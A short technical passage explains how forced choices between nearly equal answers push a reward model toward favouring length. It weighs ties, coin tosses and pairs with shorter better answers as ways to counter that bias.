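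Asking the judge to look more closely and pick a winner may not help. If the difference in quality is tiny, the judge is likely to choose based on features such as length, and a reward model trained on those labels would give length more weight. Picking the winner by coin toss would avoid this bias towards longer answers.

A designer who suspects that the reward model favours longer answers could instead collect pairs in which the better answer is clearly shorter. Each such pair counters the weight on length more directly than a tie does. But this works only for features the designer can name and measure, and too many such pairs would make the reward model prefer short answers even when they are no better. A genuine tie stops affecting the weight once the two answers receive equal rewards.
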